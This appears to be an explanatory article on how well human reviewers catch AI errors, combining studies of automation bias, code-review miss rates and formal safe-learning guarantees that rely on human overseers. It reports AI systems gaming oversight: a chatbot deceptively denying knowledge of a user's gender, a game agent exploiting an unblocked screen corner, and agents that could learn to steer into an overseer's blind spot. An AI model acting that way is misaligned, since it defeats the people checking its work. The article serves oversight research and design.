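Reviewers who check AI systems often get help from one. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Some questions asked whether a chatbot had been deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. Separate groups of three answered it with one of two kinds of help.

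In one method, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument, without recommending one. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, which was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. On questions about different cultures, however, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

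On questions where "the AI" was wrong, the groups gave the right answer 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent of the time with Sonnet's help. "The AI" here means Sonnet answering the same questions on its own, and the advice people saw could be different. On two of the eight sets of questions, for instance, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was assisting. The 20.6 percent is therefore not the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. The figures show that people with help did worse on the questions Sonnet gets wrong by itself, which are the questions where an overseer of Sonnet is needed most.

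For every 1,000 questions, the published percentages give these numbers of right answers:

| | Sonnet right on its own (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong on its own (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Groups with Sonnet's help | 546 | 71 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the groups corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors. Gemini's help raised overall accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 percent but lowered it from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the questions Gemini got wrong on its own. Judged only by overall accuracy, Gemini's help would seem to have made people better overseers.

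Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons may not show the effect of the help itself. They ran the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The fall was similar with both kinds of help, so a chance difference between groups is a less likely explanation, but still a possible one.

The robot questions give the most direct evidence about misses, because they don't depend on what "the AI" answered elsewhere. Without help, the groups approved 10 percent of a set of detailed but unsafe plans, compared with 19 percent with Sonnet's help and 15 percent with Gemini's. With help, they also approved more of the safe plans, so they raised fewer false alarms even as they missed more unsafe plans.

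Offering alternatives did little to protect people when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. On deception questions where Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 percent of the time, even though they could not see which one Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, a chatbot had answered a question in a way that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people without help called the denial deceptive. Sonnet's list included the argument that the denial was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the list agreed with it. The study cannot show whether such people read the conversation carefully and found the argument convincing, or skimmed the conversation because they already had an answer.

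### What overall accuracy hides

Someone who approves every output of a system that is right 99 percent of the time is also right 99 percent of the time, and misses every error. Help that makes people agree with the system more often can therefore look like an improvement. If it raises people's accuracy by *g* where the system is right and lowers it by *l* where the system is wrong, overall accuracy changes by

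(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *l*

With Sonnet's help, *g* was 7.3 percentage points and *l* was 16.1. At those values, help raises overall accuracy whenever the system is wrong on less than about 31 percent of questions. Sonnet was wrong on 35 percent, so overall accuracy fell slightly. If the system were wrong on only 1 percent, with *g* and *l* unchanged, its help would raise overall accuracy by about 7 points. On the questions it got wrong, people's failure rate would still rise from 63 to 79 percent. The more reliable the system is, the less its errors affect overall accuracy, and the easier it is to overlook that people catch fewer of them.

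An operator should therefore test reviewers separately on faulty and correct outputs, with the same AI help they will have at work. The test should include their usual other tasks and a long run of correct outputs before the first faulty one. No published correction factor can replace this test, because the effect of trust depends on what reviewers believe about the system, what else they have to do and what consequences they would face for missing an error.

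## Allowing for faulty output that looks right

A reviewer who distrusts the system and reads every output can still approve a faulty one, because people can look straight at a fault without recognising it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who proofreads an email carefully and misses a repeated word. A rule that a person must review every output can stop reviewers from skipping some, but a reviewer who reads a faulty output and finds nothing wrong has followed the rule, and the log will record a completed review.

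Eye-tracking research on radiologists suggests this kind of miss is common. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine, who recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30 percent of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25 percent, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the other 45 percent, they looked at it for longer and still did not report it.

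These proportions depend on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of colon scans in which radiologists almost never missed something because they had not looked at it. The 0.6-second cut-off is also crude because, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out, some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. That makes it hard to tell failures of recognition from failures of judgement, but it doesn't affect the count of missed nodules that the radiologists had looked at.

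### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in people who oversee a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, while others had realised only after something went wrong that they had not been paying attention.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automated checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

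In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a requirement in the written brief. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. The other 61 percent include four defects that people noticed but failed to fix, so the miss rate in the strict sense was 55 percent. Success varied greatly between tasks:

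| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
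| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The overall figure could be too high or too low for real work. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Self-rated beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but those groups had only six and seven people. On the other hand, two thirds of the agent's outputs were faulty. Given the low-prevalence effect, the same people would probably miss more defects from an agent that was usually right.

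### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each task. In the billing task, for example, the code had to subtract refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the example in the brief would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The 43 unresolved tasks broke down as follows:

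| What the participant did | Unresolved tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 tasks, people had already done some checking of their own, so a rule requiring it would have made no difference. More than half of the failures came from checks that were not aimed at anything in particular.

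One generic check was to ask the agent to review its own code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) suggests that passing such a check is weak evidence that the code is right. The paper tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. Nearly four in ten of their wrong solutions passed the agents' own checks, and only about half of the solutions that passed were right. That share would be higher for an agent that made fewer mistakes, but a passed self-check would still not rule out a defect.

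After the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, participants resolved 51 percent of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28 percent in the first. They added their own checks in about 92 percent of tasks in both halves, but in the second half those checks exposed the defect more often (57 percent of tasks, up from 42), and participants were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Overseers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed, so the first-half figure of 28 percent may be the better guide to their performance.

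### Feeling thorough and being thorough

In 34 (79 percent) of the 43 tasks where participants did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved it. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their success.

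Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar gap in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, which are short statements in code about what a function's result must satisfy. The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which means they could barely tell good assertions from bad. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

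Explanations did not help programmers overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. Adding AI-written explanations to a review screen could therefore make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, encountered this problem with an interface they had designed to help people check an AI agent's work. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that the agent had found by browsing the web. The new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the standard one, a difference that could easily be chance. But when people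 accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one.

In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. In another of the team's studies, the agent failed to find a child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six people affected noticed.

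In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's sense of their own thoroughness was somewhat more informative than their confidence. After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Their ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they resolved a silent defect and 3.5 when they did not. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.9 points higher on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves low ones. A low rating may mean that a reviewer did less than usual, but an operator can't use the ratings to find the most careful reviewer on a team. Finding a defect may also have made participants feel thorough in retrospect.

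Finding a fault seems to take time, but a minimum review time would not ensure that people find it. In the coding study, participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to fix, and the difference was smaller. Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Participants in the coding study also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task, yet they resolved one in 12 timetable defects, compared with nine in 12 billing defects.

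Monitoring a reviewer's activity could be misleading. Participants spent 62 percent of their time without typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43 percent when they did not, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement made no difference, and neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the outcomes. An operator who treated pauses as inattention might reprimand reviewers who were doing the job properly.

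### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

A visible failure might remind people that the agent makes mistakes. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task whose code failed its checks. When a task with correct code came between the two, they resolved only 1 of 11.

This could mean that one success is enough to restore people's trust, but the samples are very small. The 11 tasks came from six people and the 24 from twelve. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but a simple comparison of the counts would no longer be significant if the smaller group had resolved one more defect. The published percentages also imply that participants resolved 14 silent defects after a visible failure, while these two groups account for only 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems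 right. An operator should not rely on occasional visible failures to keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is too limited to show how quickly the effect fades.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether having more time and access to independent sources helps overseers catch AI errors. The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

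Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But on questions of factual knowledge, participants did best when they asked the model nothing, and conversations that led to right answers were shorter on average (4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6). Recchia's team suspects that people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

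The reanalysis doesn't prove that cross-examination is useless, because people probably cross-examine more when they find a question hard. The pattern also didn't appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which got 75 percent of the questions right when asked directly. People who talked to it got 69 percent right, significantly fewer than the model alone. A second group first read the model's arguments for both answers and got 73 percent right, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

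The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), contains enough detail to work out a miss rate. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly, so 62.5 percent did not. In 20 of those 72 cases, the success owed little to oversight, because the model supported the right answer during the conversation even though it had given the wrong one when first asked. People who had read arguments for both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and they found no similar advantage with the different kind of help they tried next.

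People had much better conditions in that main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, also written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was again right on 75 percent of the questions. People with the list scored 73 percent and people without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

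Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent, so participants must have rejected at least as many right answers as wrong ones, even though each did roughly 16 hours of research. A separate group of ten people who used no AI also scored 73 percent. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The group is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but its results give no sign that seeing the answer helped.

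After their research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction can be a reason for somewhat more confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and never discredits a right one. If the research finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

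0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%

But a well-calibrated reviewer would still lose confidence in wrong answers on average. For 60 percent of them, confidence would rise from 75 to 83 percent, and for the other 40 percent it would fall to zero, for an average of 50 percent. A rise in average confidence suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to evidence that supported only part of an answer.

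The lists of points to check may have made this worse. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the points on the lists for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A reviewer could follow the whole list and confirm several true statements without finding the mistake.

The participants were not specialists, so the results apply most directly to overseers who know less about the subject than the system does. An expert might recognise errors that the participants could not. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, though, especially if training favours errors that people find convincing.

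### Inspection before AI

Historical figures from code inspection and similar work show that people missed a large share of errors long before AI wrote any code. In 1976, Michael Fagan reported that inspection teams at IBM had found 82 percent of the defects in one product, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Later inspection teams typically found 60 to 80 percent, and *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates that one person working alone would find only 20 to 40 percent. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) lists experiments in which researchers planted errors and counted how many people found. As miss rates, the figures are:

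| Historical evidence | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| IBM inspection teams, 1976 | 18% |
| Later code inspection teams | 20–40% |
| One code inspector (estimate) | 60–80% |
| Planted program faults, 1978–1997 | 50–78% |
| Planted spreadsheet errors, 1992 and 1997 | 34–49% |

Studies of real products can count only the defects someone eventually found, so their true miss rates were probably higher than reported. The range is also much wider than the table suggests. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that inspections found 34 percent of defects on average, with results from 8.5 to 92.7 percent.

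Speed accounts for some of the variation. In one study that *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites, inspectors who covered 200 lines of code an hour instead of 50 found fewer than half as many faults per line. The same source reports that people who proofread faster also catch fewer spelling errors.

The coding-agent study left 61 percent of silent defects unresolved, which is therefore unremarkable for one person checking code. An operator who expects a lone reviewer to stop most subtle defects in AI-written code is expecting more than lone reviewers usually managed with code written by people.

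### Different miss rates for different errors

An average miss rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Participants in the coding study failed to resolve 25 percent of the billing defects and 92 percent of the timetable defects. Both figures are rough because each comes from only 12 attempts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

If half of an agent's defects were like the billing one and half like the timetable one, reviewers would let 58 percent through. If an update made nine in ten of them like the timetable one, reviewers would let 85 percent through, even though they were checking as before.

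Catch rates for each kind of error also need false-alarm rates beside them. In the study by Kaufman and Murali, only 10 percent of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion about one function, and 8 percent rejected the correct one. For another function, 82 percent rejected the incorrect assertion, and 82 percent also rejected the correct one. Programmers found both assertions about the first function plausible and both about the second suspicious. Catch rates alone would make the second error look much easier to catch, when programmers were almost unable to tell right from wrong in either case.

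## Working out what the guarantee is worth

Rarity, long hours, trust and plausible-looking faults all affect an oversight guarantee by changing the miss rate (*m*). To work out what the guarantee is worth, an operator also needs the number of outputs (*N*), the base rate of errors (*p*) and the coverage (*q*).

An output contains an error with probability *p*. A person reviews it with probability *q* and then catches the error with probability 1 − *m*. Review therefore stops a share *q*(1 − *m*) of all errors, and the chance that an output becomes an escape is

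E = *p* × (1 − *q*(1 − *m*))

The expected number of escapes is *N* × E. If the outputs are independent of one another, the chance of no escape at all is

(1 − E)ᴺ

Suppose a person reviews all of 10,000 outputs, one output in 1,000 contains an error, and the reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. E, the share of outputs with a missed error, is then 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.03 percent. The operator should expect three errors to get through, and the chance of at least one is about 95 percent.

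The table shows how the result depends on *m*, with everything else unchanged. Its last column gives the number of outputs after which the chance of at least one escape reaches 5 percent.

| Miss rate | Expected escapes in 10,000 outputs | Chance of no escape | Outputs until a 5% chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 10 | 0.005% | 51 |
| 30% | 3 | 5% | 171 |
| 10% | 1 | 37% | 513 |
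| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 5,100 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 95% | 10,300 |

For a 95 percent chance of no escape, *m* must be about 0.5 percent or less. Few people in the experiments came near that. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 could reach it only by objecting to about 72 percent of sound outputs.

Gaps in coverage weaken the guarantee as much as misses do. A reviewer who caught every error they saw but saw only 95 percent of outputs would let through half an error on average, and the chance that no error got through would be 61 percent. If a filter chooses which outputs the reviewer sees, *q* should be the share of faulty outputs that reach the reviewer. In the example based on Turan's model, the guard escalated half of the agent's actions but 10 of the 11 dangerous ones, so *q* is 91 percent rather than 50 percent.

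### What rarer errors do to the total

Suppose a developer improves a system so that errors fall from 1 percent of outputs to 0.1 percent. Because errors are rarer, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. If the reviewer checks every output, the number of errors that get through falls from 20 to 4 per 10,000 outputs, but each remaining error is twice as likely to be missed.

Fewer errors escape review whenever the miss rate *m* rises by a smaller factor than the error rate *p* falls. A reviewer who starts by missing 20 percent of errors can get at most five times worse, so a tenfold fall in errors must at least halve the escapes. A very good reviewer's miss rate can rise by a larger factor. In Lijo's model of ideal checking time, the rise in *m* completely cancelled the fall in *p*.

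The low-prevalence effect is therefore usually a poor argument against making a system more reliable. But because of it, combining the new base rate with the old miss rate underestimates escapes, and in the first example would predict 2 instead of 4. The gain can also disappear if people use the better system more. At 50,000 outputs instead of 10,000, the operator is back to 20 escapes.

### Easy, hard and severe errors

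If a quarter of errors are hard, a reviewer with an average miss rate of 30 percent could be missing 10 percent of the easy errors and 90 percent of the hard ones. Of the ten errors expected in 10,000 outputs, 2.5 would be hard, and they would account for 2.25 of the 3 expected misses. Training that eliminated every miss on easy errors would still leave three quarters of the misses.

If outputs are independent and the mix of errors stays the same, the average still gives the right number of escapes and the right chance of none. It can badly misstate the harm, though, if severe errors are harder or easier to catch than others. An operator who knows how often each kind of error occurs can calculate expected harm as

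*N* × Σ *pᵢ* × (1 − *qᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*)) × *hᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is the harm from one escape of kind *i*, and the sum runs over all kinds.

Suppose one error in 20 is severe and does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the reviewer misses severe errors at the average rate of 30 percent, the chance that at least one gets through in 10,000 outputs is 14 percent, and the expected harm is about 150 times that of one ordinary error. If the reviewer misses 90 percent of severe errors, the chance rises to 36 percent and the expected harm to about 450 times that of one ordinary error. The average miss rate could still be 30 percent, because the reviewer might miss only 27 percent of ordinary errors.

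Severe errors may sometimes be easier to notice, in which case the average miss rate overstates how often overseers miss them. But an operator shouldn't assume this, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. A guarantee about severe harm needs a miss rate measured on severe errors.

### When errors come in clusters

Errors are often not independent, because one flaw in a model or its instructions can cause errors in many outputs. Suppose errors come in batches of ten identical ones, with one batch per 10,000 outputs on average. If the reviewer either spots the pattern or misses the whole batch, the expected number of escapes is still three. But the chance that a period has no escapes rises from 5 to 74 percent, and nearly all other periods have ten or more.

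Clustering therefore makes a clean record less informative. Three clean periods in a row would be almost impossible with independent errors and the same average, but would happen 41 percent of the time with these batches. Misses can also cluster. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of errors in half the periods and 50 percent in the other half, about 19 percent of periods will be clean even when the errors themselves are independent.

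A cluster of errors does less harm if the reviewer's misses within it are independent and the operator can react. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of errors is almost certain to catch at least one in a batch of ten. If the operator stops the system at the first catch and fixes the flaw, an average of about 0.4 errors per batch escape, instead of 3. But the chance of a period with no escaped errors is still 74 percent, because the reviewer misses the first error in 30 percent of batches.

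That first miss matters most when one escape does irreversible harm. The operator then needs to know the chance of no escapes over the whole time the system will run, because the expected number of escapes is a poor guide. An agent that produces 10,000 outputs a month produces 120,000 in a year. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the miss rate can be no higher than about 0.04 percent for a 95 percent chance of no escapes that year.

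### A person who blocks every catastrophe

Some formal schemes for safe AI avoid this problem by assuming that the human never makes a fatal mistake. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so it normally has to take a harmful action before it can learn not to. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent even the first harmful action by having a person watch the agent.

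The human overseer sees each action before it takes effect and, if it is catastrophic, blocks it and substitutes a safe one. The researchers define a catastrophic action as one the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. The overseer therefore cannot apply the wrong standard, but can still fail to notice what the agent is about to do. After a few hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained on the overseer's decisions, takes over permanently.

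The agent can learn without a single catastrophe only if first the person and then the Blocker catch every catastrophic action. The person must also have time to react, and a last-moment intervention must be enough to avert the harm. In three Atari video games, Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that could be averted at the last moment, and they slowed the games down while two of the researchers acted as overseers for 4.5 hours.

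In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were simple, the agents caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it. That fiftyfold improvement still leaves about 100 deaths in a million frames.

A single miss disproves the claim of zero catastrophes, although the number of catastrophes grows only in proportion to the miss rate, *m*. Even after mastering Pong, the agent kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames because it periodically forgot the penalty. At that rate, it would make 1,000 attempts in 100 million frames. A Blocker that missed 0.1 percent of them would let one through on average. To have a 95 percent chance of blocking them all, it would need a miss rate of about 0.005 percent.

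Human mistakes can also have effects after the person stops supervising, because the Blocker learns from them. An early Blocker for Road Runner worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked, which let it repeat the first level and collect more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. One retraining isn't enough to establish that the wrong labels caused all of the difference, but the result suggests that a few human errors can make a Blocker much less reliable.

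The corner exploit also shows that the miss rate, *m*, may not stay constant. An agent that gains from missed errors will repeat whatever gets past the check, so *m* can rise as the agent learns.

The person's task becomes harder as the agent becomes safer. In Pong, one observation in 166 was catastrophic at first, and the person collected the 120 examples the Blocker needed in about four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that the same work would have taken 110 days if only one observation in 100,000 had been catastrophic. A person watching that long for such rare events would face both the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement, so the assumption of no misses would be least plausible in that case.

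### Agents that ask a mentor for help

In another group of results, the agent decides when it needs help and asks a human, called a mentor or advisor, who then chooses the action. The human no longer has to notice errors, so *m* has no exact counterpart. Oversight may instead fail because the mentor chooses a fatal action, or because the agent doesn't ask when it should, which is a gap in coverage.

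*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that an agent that can delegate actions to an advisor can come close to the best possible long-run performance in an environment with traps, meaning states that permanently destroy value. The advisor can be quite incompetent. It needs only some minimum probability of choosing the best action in each situation, but it must have zero probability of entering a trap.

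That requirement is essential because the agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If the advisor had even a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a fatal action, the agent could classify that action as safe and take it without asking. The proof does not apply in this case and gives no weaker bound for it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case among the theories of the world it finds most credible. They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event of a given kind unless its mentor has already caused one. The theorem holds even if the mentor is fallible, but once the mentor has caused a catastrophe, it no longer rules out the agent causing another of the same kind.

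The protection weakens gradually, however, when measured as a probability. The chance of the catastrophe is at most the chance that the mentor ever causes it plus the small chance that the agent does. If the agent asks 1,000 times and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the mentor adds about 0.1 percentage points to that limit.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches. A person may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. This supports their design over the one in *Trial without Error*, but only where the person can do the task.

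In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow for an imperfect mentor. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of avoiding it throughout, then compare the agent's result with what the mentor would have achieved by acting at every step. Under certain conditions, as the number of steps grows, the gap falls towards zero and the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

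This guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.03 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step would survive 10,000 steps about 5 percent of the time, and the theorem would guarantee the agent roughly the same chance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the result becomes trivial if the mentor's long-run chance of survival falls to zero. They want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such person exists.

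The theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so they may be wrong about a situation but must give the same answer whenever it recurs. It does not cover a tired mentor who is usually right but occasionally slips, although much of the evidence on human checking concerns people like that.

The other conditions are demanding too. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that without restrictions on the class, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of cases is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfect.

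### Versions that allow the human to miss

A few later results include the human's misses in the bound itself. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people supervise an AI driver in a simulator and take the wheel when necessary. The analysis uses two error rates. The chance that the human's own action is unsafe is at most ε, and the chance that the human fails to intervene when the agent acts unsafely is at most κ, which is close to *m*. The expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is then at most

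(ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later failures count, and K′ measures how much freedom the human gives the agent.

This bound weakens gradually, rising linearly with κ, but the multiplier is large. With the experiments' γ of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error rates by 100. A κ of 30 percent therefore gives a bound of at least 30 failures, which is no use to anyone who needs to avoid even one failure. To bring the bound below one, ε and κ must add up to less than 1 percent. The bound is also a worst case, so it is no lower for an agent that seldom does anything unsafe.

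The bound is too optimistic in one respect. The formula for κ measures how many possible unsafe actions the human would let pass, and the proof assumes that the agent does not concentrate its choices on them. But an agent can do this when actions are continuous, like steering angles. A driver with a small blind spot could miss far more unsafe actions than κ suggests if the agent learned to steer into it, much as the Road Runner agent learned to use the corner of the screen.

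*HAIM-DRL* (2024), another method for training AI drivers, also assumes a small upper limit on failures to intervene. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead relaxes the assumption that the teacher drives well. An imperfect teacher takes over when the student's action looks sufficiently worse than the teacher's own. Safety violations in training are at most the teacher's own plus terms that depend on the threshold for stepping in and on how much more reward the student earns. The theorem still assumes that the comparison that triggers a takeover is accurate, so it doesn't cover a teacher who fails to step in when needed.

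*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that systems of this kind generally leave the human to monitor the agent and decide when to step in. It instead gives both jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback. The person sees only the failures the second agent does not handle. These are likely to be rarer and harder to spot, so a miss rate measured when the person did all the monitoring would probably be too low for this setup.

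### Average performance and the first catastrophe

Suppose an operator guarantees that, on average, no more than 5 errors per 10,000 outputs will get through. If 0.1 percent of outputs contain errors and reviewers check every output, the operator can tolerate a miss rate of 50 percent, whether the system produces 10,000 outputs or a million. Reviewers of ordinary ability can meet that standard. If the operator instead guarantees a 95 percent chance that no errors get through, the tolerable miss rate falls as output grows, from 0.5 percent for 10,000 outputs to 0.005 percent for a million.

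The same distinction appears in learning theory. Regret is the gap between an agent's performance and a benchmark, and the usual goal is for average regret per step to approach zero. An agent that made 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million would be on course to meet that goal, because its error rate would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. But if each mistake could be fatal, the lower rate would be irrelevant, because the number of mistakes would still have grown tenfold. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe, beyond the risk the mentor would have run, to approach zero.

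An average guarantee is also safe only if the harm from each missed error stays contained. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world where some actions can't be undone. The proof first shows that the agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, because one disaster could ruin the reward from every later step.

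The guarantee requires a great deal of human help. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the limit on how often the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −1/22, ignoring smaller factors, so it falls by only about half after a million steps. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the researchers acknowledge is a major unsolved problem.

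Most operators will find it easier to make escapes recoverable than to make reviewers nearly perfect. If only a share *r* of escapes does permanent harm, the chance of permanent harm from one output is *r* × E. In the example of 10,000 outputs and a 30 percent miss rate, backups that reversed 99 percent of escapes would raise the chance of avoiding permanent harm from 5 to 97 percent. Without backups, the reviewer would have to miss only 0.3 percent of errors to achieve the same result.

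## Adding a second reviewer or an automated monitor

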